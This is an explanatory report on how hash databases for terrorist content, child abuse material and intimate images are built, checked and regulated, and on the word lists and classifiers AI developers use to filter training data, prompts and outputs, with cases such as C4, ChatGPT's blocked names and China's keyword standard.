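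The user can appeal to the site that removed the upload, and GIFCT requires every member to be able to receive and act on such appeals. But an appeal on one site does not change the database.

Suppose a human rights archive uploads the ISIL execution film as evidence of a war crime, and a site deletes it. The archive appeals, and the site restores the film. The hash correctly stays in the database, because ISIL made the film and it therefore meets the criteria. The site would have no reason to record a disagreement, since the entry and the match were both correct and the only mistake was deleting this upload. If another site then deletes the archive's film, the archive has to appeal again there.

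Sending users to the platforms makes practical sense when the mistake is about context, because the platform has the upload and can see who posted it and why, while GIFCT has only a hash. It works less well when the database entry itself is wrong, because the platform that hears the appeal cannot remove another company's hash. The platform can leave feedback, but the user cannot make it do so, and the company that submitted the hash may never hear of the complaint.

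### The objections and the 2021 assessment

In a July 2020 letter to GIFCT's executive director, Nick Rasmussen, a group of civil society organisations objected to the growing use and scope of the database and to a "persistent lack of transparency" (CDT, 2020). They also warned that government seats on GIFCT's advisory committee risked "extra-legal censorship". A government normally needs a legal basis to have a video removed, but a company can delete it under its terms of service.

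GIFCT commissioned Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy, to assess its effect on human rights. The assessment came out in July 2021, shortly before GIFCT (2021) proposed wider criteria. Its main finding was a bias towards Islamist content, which was a predictable result of borrowing the UN list for ISIL and Al-Qaida. Muslims and Arabic speakers who post news or commentary about these groups are more likely to be caught by mistake if the database contains little material from other groups.

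GIFCT presents its wider criteria partly as a remedy for the bias, which it attributes to the counterterrorism field in general. The published figures support that claim only for attackers' footage. The far-right attacks in Christchurch, Halle and Buffalo account for 56% of the hashes with an attack label, but only about 13% of all hashes have such a label. Most of the rest have behavioural labels, which describe what the material does rather than which ideology it promotes, so the figures cannot show whether the database as a whole is still biased.

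Critics also fear the loss of evidence. Videos made by armed groups can help identify killers and victims, and a site that deletes them may destroy the only accessible copy. Verfassungsblog's *The moderation of extremist content is prone to error* (2022) argues that expanded policies on extremism often erase human rights documentation, counterspeech and art. The essay covers company and government policies in general, so it does not show how much of the loss comes from shared hashes. The Global Network Initiative specifically lists lost evidence as a risk of hash sharing, but credits GIFCT with steps to limit that risk, such as consulting civil society and reporting regularly.

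In response to concerns about government influence, GIFCT says that governments have no access to the database and that their representatives only advise. It says six national governments, the European Union and a UN counter-terrorism body have had seats on its advisory committee, where civil society holds a majority by design. The lack of access would prevent officials from adding videos themselves, but they could still influence the criteria, on which the committee can advise.

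GIFCT (2022) reported two other changes since BSR's assessment: its own staff had taken over management of the database from the former consortium of companies, and it had adopted a human rights policy. GIFCT's *Updates to Our Human Rights Policy* (May 2026) promised specific measures of the effectiveness and impact of its technical tools. GIFCT is also preparing a review of its work in the five years since the assessment.

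Those measures would fill a gap that critics with quite different worries have noticed. The Counter Extremism Project, which wants platforms to remove more extremist material, complained in *GIFCT Webinar Reveals Little About Use of Hashing Database* that GIFCT had announced 40,000 hashes, then 200,000, without showing how much content companies had removed with them. GIFCT's account of the database for 2025 details its size and labels but still gives no figures for matches, removals or successful appeals. Without these figures, outsiders cannot test whether its use leads to too little removal or too much.

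### The 2024 review

In 2024 GIFCT convened a working group on the database's accuracy and transparency. Researchers from START, a US-based research consortium on terrorism, led the group and wrote its report. The group also included member companies and experts from six government and civil society organisations. GIFCT's *Year Four Working Groups* gives a schedule of about five meetings between April and October.

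The review identified barriers that kept members from giving feedback on each other's hashes, and made recommendations on the criteria and accuracy. In February 2025, GIFCT (2025) committed to implementing recommendations throughout that year.

The published figures show that about 2% of hashes had feedback at the end of both 2024 and 2025. Rounding could hide a small improvement, and feedback was only one part of the review. Members' own reviews had already slightly reduced the total number of hashes during 2024, before the recommendations took effect. For 2026, GIFCT planned another group to look at refining the database, with a focus on audio, web addresses and how users move between platforms.

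### Who belongs to GIFCT

GIFCT had 33 members at the end of 2024. In 2025 seven companies joined: Anthropic, SoundCloud, Roblox, TikTok, GitHub, Snap and 4D Hype. X (formerly Twitter) left, bringing the total to 39. By November 2026 there were 44 members, according to GIFCT (2026).

None of the seven newcomers is among the platforms that GIFCT listed at the end of 2025 as using the database or connecting to it. Members also get research, briefings and alerts during attacks, so a company can belong without checking uploads against the hashes. GIFCT says the database's users are mainly services built around content that people post. Hashes of known material are less useful for judging new text from a chatbot such as Anthropic's Claude, though they could still identify a known image that someone uploads.

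The companies remain in control. Meta, Microsoft and YouTube have permanent seats on GIFCT's operating board, and members elect companies to the other seats. Discord and Twitch took the first two elected seats for 2026. GIFCT links this change to the recommendations of the 2021 assessment and is adding a third elected seat. It is also restructuring the advisory body through which governments and civil society take part.

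GIFCT said X left to focus on its internal safety work. In August 2024, GIFCT members had worried that X's seat on the board damaged the group's credibility, partly because of Hamas material on X, according to a Sunday Times report summarised in BusinessWorld's *Anti-terror tech group worried Musk's X membership threatens its credibility*. GIFCT has not linked X's departure to these concerns.

X was still among the database's listed users at the end of 2024. GIFCT's account of how companies review and remove their own hashes does not cover companies that have left, so it is unclear who would now correct a wrong entry that X submitted.

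## How are hashes of child abuse and intimate images checked before platforms act on them?

Organisations that list child abuse images usually want two or three trained people to agree before adding a hash, because a platform may remove a matching upload and report the person who posted it without anyone there looking at the picture. By contrast, a moderator at one GIFCT member company can add a hash of terrorist content to the shared database without a second opinion. For intimate images of adults, people can submit hashes of their own pictures, and nobody checks them until a platform finds a match.

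### How many people have to agree?

Suspected child abuse images reach reviewers mainly through hotlines, which are nonprofits such as the IWF that take reports from the public and ask hosting companies to remove illegal material. Police find other images during investigations. The reviewers' decisions determine which images thousands of automated checks will search for.

In *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?*, Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou (2026) of Delft University of Technology studied how reviewers reach those decisions. They interviewed 14 experts from seven organisations, including the Dutch police, Interpol, the IWF, hotlines in Canada and the Netherlands, and GIFCT. NCMEC did not respond to their invitation. Five of the organisations keep hash databases, and the paper refers to them by letter to protect the details of their procedures.

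| Organisation | Votes needed to add an image | Can reviewers see earlier votes? | Items in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Three identical votes | No | 2–10 million |
| B | No set number; members add hashes directly | Unknown | 2–10 million |
| C | Three, under very narrow criteria | Yes | Under 500,000 |
| D | One, two, three or more, depending on the image | Sometimes | 2–10 million |
| E | Two (formerly three) | Yes | Over 10 million |

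At organisation A, software first compares a batch of up to 2 million files with the existing list and removes any matches, so people review only new files. If reviewers disagree about an image, it goes back into the queue for more votes and joins the list once three people have identified it as abuse material. An image that divides reviewers evenly could therefore be listed if it happens to get three positive votes before three negative ones.

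Organisation E dropped the third vote after an internal evaluation found that it added little. Each extra vote requires another person to look at the image, and all 14 experts spoke of the psychological strain. One called triple verification a "massive waste of time and reviewers". Others thought it was worth the time and strain because the process protects victims, and one of them preferred a smaller, more accurate database to a larger, less reliable one. For the future, seven experts favoured two reviewers and seven favoured three. Several wanted the number to depend on how clear the image is.

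Reviewing an image carefully at the start can mean that nobody has to view it again. Police have identified more than 27,400 children in abuse images, according to NCMEC's *Helping Child Survivors* (2024). Survivors told NCMEC that they fear strangers will recognise them, and some avoid leaving the house. Slow verification also harms them, since platforms cannot match an image that is still waiting for its third vote.

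### The Dutch police experiment

Rottier and colleagues also tested how much expert reviewers agree. In May 2025 they worked with the Dutch National Police, where one expert had already classified 2,031 images and videos. Two more experts, who do this work every day, classified them again. They could label each file as child abuse material, as a second illegal category, or as "Other".

For 1,000 of the items, neither expert could see anyone else's votes. For the remaining 1,031, they could open a tab showing the earlier votes. The police system records some near-identical files separately, so the results cover 1,140 files in the blind phase and 1,373 in the open phase.

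The two experts agreed on 89.4% of files when they voted blind and 97.1% when they could see earlier votes. These percentages make the experts look more consistent than they are, because two people who labelled files at random would also agree on many. If each of them randomly labelled 80% of files as abuse material and 20% as something else, both would choose "abuse material" for 64% of files and "something else" for 4%, so they would agree on 68%.

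Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. If *o* is the share of files on which the reviewers agree and *e* is the share on which they would agree by chance, then kappa is (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With 89.4% observed agreement and 68% expected by chance, kappa is 0.214 / 0.32, or 0.67, which matches the 0.670 that Rottier and colleagues found for the blind phase. When reviewers could see earlier votes, kappa rose to 0.893.

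Higher agreement need not mean higher accuracy. If the first reviewer clicks the wrong button and an unsure second reviewer follows, they agree on a wrong answer. A second reviewer who could not see the first vote might have exposed the mistake. One of the Dutch experts acknowledged looking at colleagues' answers in doubtful cases, and said that a familiar colleague's vote carried more weight than a newcomer's. But the experts also said they would not follow a vote they could not defend in court.

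Results by file type suggest that seeing colleagues' votes influenced reviewers most when the decision was hard. For single images, which give reviewers less information than videos, kappa rose from 0.601 to 0.893 once the votes were visible. For videos, it rose only from 0.812 to 0.829. One expert also agreed with the other slightly more often when voting third (98.0%) than when voting second (96.2%), although such a small difference could easily have another cause. The two phases used different files, which may explain part of the rise in agreement.

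The researchers then compared all three votes, including the original one, for the files in the open phase. All three experts agreed on 1,257 of the 1,373 files. At least one disagreed on the other 116, or 8.4%. (The paper gives this number as 126, which does not fit its own total.)

The 8% is a rate of disagreement, but Rottier and colleagues discuss it as if it were a false positive rate, which would be alarming for a list that can lead to arrests. Some of the disputed files may have been abuse material that one expert missed, and under the three-vote rule a disputed file would not have gone onto the list without further review. The study had no independent way to establish the right answer, since it defined the truth as three matching votes.

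The figures also suggest that the two later experts did not simply follow the first, whose vote they could see. They disagreed with each other on only 37 files, so in most of the 116 disputed cases they must have agreed with each other and outvoted the first expert. This supports having at least a second reviewer, but it is weaker evidence for a third.

### Why experts disagree

The researchers asked the two experts to explain their votes on 49 disputed items. The most common reason was that one expert had recognised the picture as part of a known series. The Dutch Supreme Court has ruled that a picture which would be lawful by itself can count as abuse material if it belongs to a series in which at least one item shows abuse. A reviewer who has never seen the series has no reason to object to the picture.

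This complicates the advice to have a person check every match. A platform moderator who opens such an image may see nothing illegal and conclude that the software made a mistake, even though the image meets the Dutch criteria. The moderator would need to know why the image is on the list, and a hash alone does not include the reason.

The experts also found it hard to judge a person's age, especially in poor-quality pictures or when the person's ethnic background was unfamiliar to them. When unsure, they tended to choose "Other", which keeps doubtful images off the list but also misses some abuse. Heavy workloads also made them more likely to miss abuse. One expert had reviewed 120,000 images the previous day, more than four a second over an eight-hour shift, and expected to have missed something.

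### The audit of NCMEC's list

In 2023, NCMEC hired Concentrix, a company that moderates content for large businesses, to review all 538,922 unique images and videos then on its child abuse hash list. Concentrix (2024) reported that 99.99% of them met the US federal definition of child pornography. NCMEC believes no other keeper of such a list had previously let outsiders check all of it.

The auditors did not confirm 59 items:

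- 50 did not meet the federal definition.
- Five were cartoons or anime, which did not meet it either.
- Two were damaged videos that would not play.
- In two, the moderators could not tell whether the person was a child or an adult.

That is about one item in 9,100. NCMEC removed all 59 within five business days.

The published accounts differ on whose procedure the auditors followed. Concentrix wrote that two moderators reviewed each item separately under Concentrix's own protocol. NCMEC wrote that the auditors used NCMEC's established review system, technology and protocols. Both may be partly right, because NCMEC staff trained the moderators, who worked at its office on its software, while Concentrix may have decided that each item needed two reviews. The audit was independent in the sense that NCMEC did not intervene once it began. But NCMEC had chosen the auditor, and Concentrix donated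 the work, which NCMEC valued at $300,000.

The question that the moderators answered matters more for the result. They knew that NCMEC had classified every item as abuse material, and the contract asked them to agree or disagree. This put them in much the same position as the Dutch experts who could see earlier votes, except that the earlier vote was always the same.

Nine moderators completed nearly 1.08 million reviews in eight weeks, spending 40–65% of their working time on them. If all nine worked eight-hour days throughout, they had about four to six seconds per review. Videos made up 60% of the items. A few seconds may be enough to confirm obvious material, but not to watch most videos to the end or think carefully about someone's age.

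The audit is still good evidence that the list did not contain many ordinary family photographs or legal adult pictures. Its error rate is far below the 8% disagreement in the Dutch study partly because the material differed. NCMEC's items had already passed three reviews, while the Dutch items had passed one. A police expert had also chosen the Dutch items to cover a range of ages and severity.

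The audit also could not measure how often software matches an innocent upload to a correct entry, which can happen because perceptual hashes of unrelated pictures can collide. It did not cover images that NCMEC had wrongly left off the list, or anything added after 2023. Removing 59 entries does not undo the reports they may already have caused, and neither organisation's account mentions a search for people whose uploads had matched those entries.

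### Inspections and appeals at the IWF

After a human rights audit by Ken Macdonald, a former chief prosecutor for England and Wales, the IWF brought in a retired judge to lead regular inspections and decide final appeals. These inspections can test whether analysts follow the law and their own procedures. Unlike Concentrix's count, they do not produce an error rate for the whole list, but they can be repeated without anyone viewing every image again.

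Unlike the NCMEC audit, appeals let people outside the organisation dispute particular decisions. They work best for the IWF's list of web addresses, because the owner of a blocked site can at least identify the page in dispute. Someone whose upload matches a hash may not know which organisation listed it, or even that a list was involved. Sexton (2026), the IWF's chief technology officer, accepts in *Separating fact from fiction*, a defence of detection technology, that there must be "robust redress mechanisms for false positives".

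Ofcom's code of practice for online services also covers errors in the lists themselves. It says a platform should get its hashes of child abuse images from an organisation with expertise in identifying them. That organisation should have arrangements to identify images correctly before listing them, review suspected mistakes, and remove wrong hashes. It should also secure the database against tampering, including by its own staff. The code is addressed to platforms, so a careless list keeper would risk losing the platforms that use its list but would not itself be in breach.

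### Hashes that nobody has checked

StopNCII takes a different approach because it is meant to spare people from showing an intimate picture to anyone. A woman who fears that a former partner will post one can select it on her phone, where software computes a hash. Only the hash goes to StopNCII, which shares it with participating platforms. The British charity SWGfL runs the service for adults, and NCMEC runs a similar one, Take It Down, for pictures of people taken before they turned 18.

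The same privacy makes misuse possible. Because StopNCII receives only a hash and never the picture, it cannot tell whether someone has instead submitted the hash of a politician's campaign photograph or a rival's lawful video.

Under Ofcom's rules for intimate images, the first time an upload matches an unverified hash, the platform should treat the match only as a reason for suspicion and review the upload. It may then remove further matches automatically if it has enough confidence in the technology. If the platform changes the settings of its perceptual matching, the next match with an unverified hash counts as the first again. Otherwise, a looser threshold could extend an earlier approval to pictures that nobody had reviewed.

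Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) allows a platform to use other software, instead of a person, to first check whether a matched picture is intimate. It sets no minimum share of matches for people to review, but recommends more human review if a platform uses unverified hashes or a loose threshold. Platforms should also consider what a mistake would cost the uploader, including lost subscriptions or advertising income.

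Checking the picture would catch the campaign photograph, but it is less useful for the rival's video. If an adult performer has posted her own work and someone else submits its hash, a reviewer will see an intimate image, just as they would with a valid submission. Sharing such an image is illegal when the person shown has not consented, and the picture usually does not show whether she has. The performer would have to complain, and the platform would have to find out who she is and whether she agreed to the posting.

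If the platform decides that a hash is wrong, it should take reasonable steps to have the hash removed from every database it uses. Under Ofcom's conditions, the platform can decide this after seeing a harmless upload if a cryptographic hash matched. With a perceptual hash, it must also reasonably believe that the two hashes are identical. These conditions partly solve the problem that GIFCT's members face when they no longer have the original file.

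Victims also need a copy of the image to submit a hash themselves. A woman whose former partner secretly filmed her has nothing to hash until the video appears online. Critics quoted in STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say* complained that traumatised victims still have to search for images of themselves.

### What the law requires

Britain requires the most checks. Its existing code recommends that large services at medium or high risk use hash matching for child abuse images, as should high-risk services that either have more than 700,000 monthly UK users or offer file storage and sharing. The recommendation covers content that users post publicly. Ofcom says platforms should check every six months whether the technology strikes the right balance between false and missed matches, and record their reasoning in writing. People should review an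 "appropriate proportion" of matches, but the code doesn't give a number.

On 16 November 2026 the government and Ofcom announced wider requirements for hash matching. Pornography sites will have to use it to find child abuse material, and other platforms will have to use it to find terrorist content, according to *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026), a press release from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The requirement on terrorist content matters for databases such as GIFCT's, which companies have so far used by choice. The measures went to Parliament the same day, and Parliament has 40 days to reject changes to the codes, so they were not yet in force in early December.

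The press release describes a platform's ability to remove a match "without anyone having to see it first" as an advantage. It is one for victims and moderators, but it also means that the accuracy of the removal depends on the reviewers who approved the entry and the software that made the match. A false match can have more serious consequences than removal, because since April 2026 British law has required services to report child abuse content they detect to the National Crime Agency. In its code, Ofcom tells platforms to consider the need to minimise false reports when they set their thresholds.

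The measures on intimate images took effect on 30 September 2026. Ofcom wants platforms to use a database at least as good as StopNCII's (Ofcom, *Detecting intimate image abuse*, 2026). Ofcom (2026) warned that firms that don't comply could be fined up to 10% of global annual revenue. By late October, Ofcom had contacted 25 high-risk services. Several were connecting to StopNCII, while several others had blocked British users instead (Ofcom, *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services*, 2026).

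US law lets platforms choose whether to search for known child abuse images. For intimate images, the Take It Down Act of 2025 (a federal law, separate from NCMEC's service of the same name) requires platforms to remove a picture within 48 hours of a valid request. They must also make reasonable efforts to find identical copies, and hashes are the obvious tool for this. Britain has passed a similar 48-hour rule, and Ofcom plans to consult on how to include it in its codes.

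The EU's restored exemption permitting voluntary scanning, Regulation 2026/1881, lasts until 3 April 2028 and covers only content without end-to-end encryption, according to the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Negotiators working on a permanent law have provisionally excluded encrypted messages from it too. They still disagree about whether companies may scan for unknown images and grooming as well as known images, and whether targeted scanning should require a judge's approval. Their next meeting is due on 8 December 2026.

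### Can police open a file that nobody has viewed?

An American company may report a hash match without opening the file, and courts disagree about whether the police then need a warrant to open it. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. If a company's employee has already looked at a picture, the police can generally look at it without a warrant, because they learn nothing beyond what the employee had already seen.

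In *United States v. Reddick* (2018) and *United States v. Miller* (2020), two federal appeals courts applied the same reasoning to matches made only by software. The *Miller* court accepted that a match made it virtually certain what the police would find, though Miller had not challenged the technology's reliability.

The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *United States v. Wilson* (2021). Google's software had matched four images attached to an e-mail, and the company reported them without anyone opening them. The court held that an officer who then viewed the images without a warrant learned what these particular files showed, which Google had not known. Another appeals court took a similar view in *United States v. Maher* (2024), but allowed the evidence because the police had relied in good faith on the law as it stood.

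The disagreement is partly about how much a match proves. *Reddick* involved PhotoDNA, whose perceptual hashes leave more room for error than cryptographic ones. Even a perfect match shows only that somebody once judged the same picture to be illegal. If the police need a warrant to open the file, a judge can first ask how reliable the match is. A company can spare the police the need for a warrant by having an employee view each match before reporting it, but this brings back the repeated viewing that hashes are meant to avoid.

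## What blocklists do AI systems use, and what do they block by mistake?

AI developers can use a blocklist to remove documents from a model's training data, to check a user's input before the model answers, or to check the model's answer before the user sees it. A company can also put a list in an AI agent's instructions and leave the matching to the model. Most entries are words or names, which software finds easily, but it is harder to tell whether the surrounding text is the kind the list keeper wanted to block.

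| Where the list applies | What a match triggers | Who can see that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer drops the document, or part of it | The developer; outsiders only if the list and the data are public |
| Prompts | A refusal or warning, sometimes a suspended account | The user sees the refusal, but usually not the entry behind it |
| Outputs | A cut-off answer or an error message | The user sees the interruption, but may take it for a technical fault |

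Mistaken blocks are hardest for outsiders to notice when they affect training data. Nobody tells the writer of a web page that a developer has left it out of the data, and a user who gets a poor answer years later cannot trace it to the missing page.

### The word list behind C4

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) is a collection of English web pages that Google researchers compiled to train a language model called T5. To keep out offensive text, they dropped every page containing any word on a public list of "bad" words, such as "sex" and "porn". The list's original purpose was to keep these words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions, where leaving them out does little harm. Dropping every page that contains the word "sex", however, may also remove advice on contraception.

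In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version made without the word list. The list had cut the collection from about 395 million pages to 365 million. The dropped pages were longer than average, so they contained about a fifth of the text.

The researchers used software to sort 100,000 of the dropped pages into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics. Some of the remaining 69% may still have been hateful or obscene, which the list was also meant to catch. But the researchers also read a sample of 50 dropped pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and 22% and 36% respectively were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about subjects like same-sex marriage.

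They also estimated how often the list removed pages in different varieties of English, using a statistical model trained on 60 million tweets to label each page with the variety it most resembled. The list had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English.

These labels describe a page's vocabulary, not its author. A page full of slang and swearing might count as African American English partly because of the same words that got it removed, which would exaggerate the gap. The list still has a weakness, because some slurs are much less offensive when members of the group they refer to use them, and a word list cannot take account of the speaker.

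About 0.07% of the pages left in C4 were in African American English. The word list accounts for little of that shortage, since restoring everything it removed would raise the share to only about 0.11%. Dodge and colleagues still advised against using blocklists to clean web text. They expected models trained on the result to work less well for minorities, and noted that people can write hateful things without using a listed word.

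### Using a word list to select documents for review

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used a word list only to select documents for a second program to examine. They wanted to train a model that lacked knowledge relevant to biological weapons, so that people who downloaded it could not easily make it help with such weapons.

A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on sensitive topics and then checked each term again. A term stayed on the list only if at least 40% of its occurrences in a sample of biology papers were in sensitive papers. The final list had 6,178 terms, including some broad ones such as "bioinformatics" and "coronaviruses".

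Software then searched every document for these terms. About 92% of the documents in the main phase of training contained fewer than two of them and stayed in without further checks. The rest went to a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to score how likely a new item is to belong to a category. The researchers removed documents that scored above a threshold.

They also tested the word list by itself. It caught 98% of the sensitive documents in their tests, but only 58% of the documents it flagged in one test, and 44% in another, were sensitive. That share was probably much lower on ordinary web text, where sensitive documents are rarer. The list flagged 8.42% of the documents in the main phase. The researchers removed only the flagged documents that also had a classifier score above 0.5, which made up 0.94% of all documents, or about one in nine of those flagged.

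Adding the classifier reduced safety only slightly. On questions about sensitive biology, where guessing would score about 25%, a model trained on unfiltered text averaged 39.7%. The average fell to 29.9% with the word list alone and 30.5% with both stages. Scores on general tests were 55.5% with the list alone and 57.4% with both, although a difference that small could be due to chance.

The classifier made mistakes too, partly because the researchers preferred losing harmless text to keeping dangerous text. For one version of the model, they set the threshold at just 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier removed documents such as a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament that ended early because of COVID-19, a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged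 that their filters probably had high false-positive rates.

### Later filters

Researchers still use plain word lists when they want to remove a subject completely. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes an experiment on whether training a model on text about AI affects how it behaves. The researchers' word list flagged 9.3% of the documents in the main phase. They chose to remove too much rather than too little, and considered the method probably unsuitable for training a commercial model.

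Another way to lose less harmless text is to filter in smaller pieces. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens (words or parts of words) from training data instead of whole documents. They tried to stop models from learning medicine while still teaching them biology. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced the models' ability in biology less than filtering documents did.

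After token filtering, the biggest models were no better at predicting medical text than unfiltered models trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. After document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Medicine stood in for dangerous subjects because the models were too small to show dangerous abilities.

A better classifier still needs a threshold. *DETER* (2026), which also used medicine as its test subject, calculated that the threshold with the best balance of precision and recall would leave 15% of medical documents in the data. It instead removed the highest-scoring documents until a fifth of all the text was gone.

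The classifier in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) made the opposite mistake. A second check of 975 documents that it had rated as severely harmful confirmed only 2.7% of the ratings and found 61% of the documents harmless. Typical false alarms were safety data sheets and computer code. The researchers could tolerate these errors because they added reflections to flagged documents instead of deleting them, so a false alarm only added an unnecessary comment to harmless text.

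Developers also filter the training data of commercial models. The Chinese company Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The company says this reduced the model's hacking skills.

### The names that ended a ChatGPT conversation

Around the start of December 2024, users found that ChatGPT would not write the name "David Mayer". 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* describes how it displayed "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the conversation. The same thing happened when a prompt asked for the name without containing it, which suggests that software was checking ChatGPT's answers, not just what users typed.

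Other names had the same effect: Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber, Brian Hood and, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*, Guido Scorza.

Two of these people had complained that ChatGPT made false statements about them. Hood, an Australian mayor, took legal action after it claimed he had been arrested for bribery, according to *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, a New York Times report reprinted in Deccan Herald. Turley, an American law professor, wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment claim against him and cited a nonexistent newspaper article.

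OpenAI may have blocked both names to stop the false statements from recurring, but it did not confirm this, and the explanation does not obviously fit everyone whose name was blocked. Turley said he had not sued and nobody had contacted him. Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, said he had not asked OpenAI to exclude him.

OpenAI confirmed only that one of its tools had mistakenly flagged "David Mayer" for privacy protection, and said it had fixed the problem. It added that ChatGPT may withhold information about some people to protect their privacy, but would not discuss individual cases. Some users guessed that someone had made a request under European privacy law. When asked, ChatGPT gave privacy concerns and incomplete data as possible reasons, but a chatbot's explanation of a separate filter is not evidence of how the filter works.

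The name had already caused trouble for another David Mayer, a theatre historian in Manchester who died in 2023 at 94. A Chechen militant on a terrorist watchlist had used "David Mayer" as an alias. The historian's family said that he had struggled to travel, that his payments had been frozen and that some of his academic correspondence had been blocked.

OpenAI would not say whether his case was related to the block in ChatGPT, and no public evidence connects the two. Some users thought the block concerned David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family. The filter had only a name to match, so it blocked answers about all of these people.

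Blocking a name quickly stops a false statement, because the developer does not have to find and change whatever in the model produces it. But it also stops every true statement that uses the name. Turley objected to being falsely accused and then "effectively erased" after he raised the error. By Tuesday 3 December ChatGPT could write "David Mayer" again, but later that week it still ended conversations over the other names.

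### China's keyword libraries

A Chinese government standard sets out how large an AI company's word list should be. The current version, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It applies mainly to generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and supports the process of registering them.

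An appendix describes a "keyword library" of at least 10,000 entries, which companies should update at least once a week. It must cover 17 categories of risk:

- Eight categories concern what the standard calls socialist core values. They include subverting state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. Each needs at least 200 keywords.
- Nine categories concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, gender, age or health. Each needs at least 100 keywords.

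These minimums add up to 2,500, so a company can decide how to distribute the other 7,500. It also chooses the words, so it both keeps the list and enforces it. The size target gives the company a reason to add doubtful words, since a shorter, more precise list would fall short of the target.

The figures are not strictly a legal requirement, because "GB/T" denotes a recommended standard and the appendix is marked "for reference". An earlier document put the keyword library in its main text, according to the contents list translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The main text of the current standard still requires companies to filter all training data, and lists keywords, classifiers and human checks as possible methods. Companies must also check what users type. If a model runs on the user's own device, the company must check the model's answers with keyword libraries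 or similar technology, which it must update regularly.

A false match can affect more than one document or question. Before collecting text from a website, a company must check a random sample, which it may do with keywords. If more than 5% of the sample contains illegal or harmful material, the company cannot use the site. Six false matches in a sample of 100 pages could therefore exclude a harmless website. The standard also calls for companies to suspend users who repeatedly enter forbidden material, so someone whose innocent questions keep matching keywords could lose access.

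The standard limits some of these mistakes. In testing, a model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, but no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The test must include at least 500 questions that the model ought to answer, including some on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and health, where a crude word list could easily block a harmless question. The limit gives less protection if the test questions are easy. US bank regulators and Ofcom set no comparable numerical limit on false matches.

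Companies must also provide a way to complain and set a deadline for handling complaints, but they don't have to tell users which word matched. The introduction to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), an English translation of the standard, questions whether the authorities can enforce its stricter measures, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they update their models.

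### Requests to block a likeness

Some people ask AI companies to put them on a blocklist. In October 2025 OpenAI stopped users of its video app Sora 2 from recreating Martin Luther King Jr. after his daughter Bernice King objected to demeaning videos. It also let representatives of other public figures request a block, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI recognised a free-speech interest in depicting historical figures, but said that these figures and their families should ultimately control how others use their likeness.

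The law review essay *Forgiveness Before Permission* criticises this approach because it leaves individuals and estates to search the internet for misuse, as victims of intimate image abuse often must. A block can also stop the app's users from using a likeness lawfully, such as in satire or a history lesson.

In a more recent dispute, companies that control the rights to Elvis Presley's music and likeness sued Suno, which makes an AI music generator, on 6 November 2026, according to *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator* (Henderson, 2026). The companies accuse Suno of copyright infringement and of violating a Tennessee law against unauthorised imitations of a performer's voice. Suno replied that it does not allow prompts for specific artists' names or songs, and that outside companies help it screen the lyrics and audio that users upload.

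The Elvis Presley estate's original complaint against Suno included nearly 50 recordings, and the estate has since added 114 audio exhibits, according to IBTimes UK's *Elvis Estate Adds 114 AI Music Examples to Suno Lawsuit* (2026). If these recordings imitate Presley, Suno's block on artists' names did not prevent it, because a name filter checks the request and not the resulting audio. The filter might also block legitimate requests by mistake, such as one for a birthday song for a child named Elvis.

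The plaintiffs want the court to stop further infringement and order Suno to destroy unauthorised copies of their works, including any in its datasets. That would go further than blocking prompts, because it would affect what Suno can use to train future models.

### Word lists compared with classifiers

| | Word list | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless text it blocks | Any text with a listed word, whatever the context | Text that resembles the harmful examples it learned from |
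| Harmful text it misses | Text that avoids the listed words | Text unlike those examples |
| Cost | Very little per document | Labelled examples, plus computing power for each document |
| How the developer can explain a decision | By naming the word that matched | By giving a score and a threshold |
| How the developer can correct a mistake | Delete or narrow the entry | Retrain it or move the threshold, which also changes other decisions |

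Classifiers can use context better than word lists, but their accuracy varies widely. *Deep Ignorance* found that a classifier could spare many harmless documents that a word list had flagged, but most of the severe ratings checked in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* were wrong. A developer therefore has to test a classifier on the kind of text it will check. The acceptable error rate also depends on what happens after a match. Removing one of many articles about the same basketball season hardly affects a model, but blocking a person's name affects everyone who shares it.

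Saving computing power is a weaker reason to use word lists than it might seem. The full two-stage filter in *Deep Ignorance* used 0.83% as much computing power as training the model. About two-thirds of that went to having other language models write and label examples, not to filtering the training data. If flagged and unflagged documents were about equally long, running the classifier on every document would have raised the total to roughly 3.5%. A developer can spare that much for a single training run, but the saving from a word list matters more to a small company or on a user's phone.

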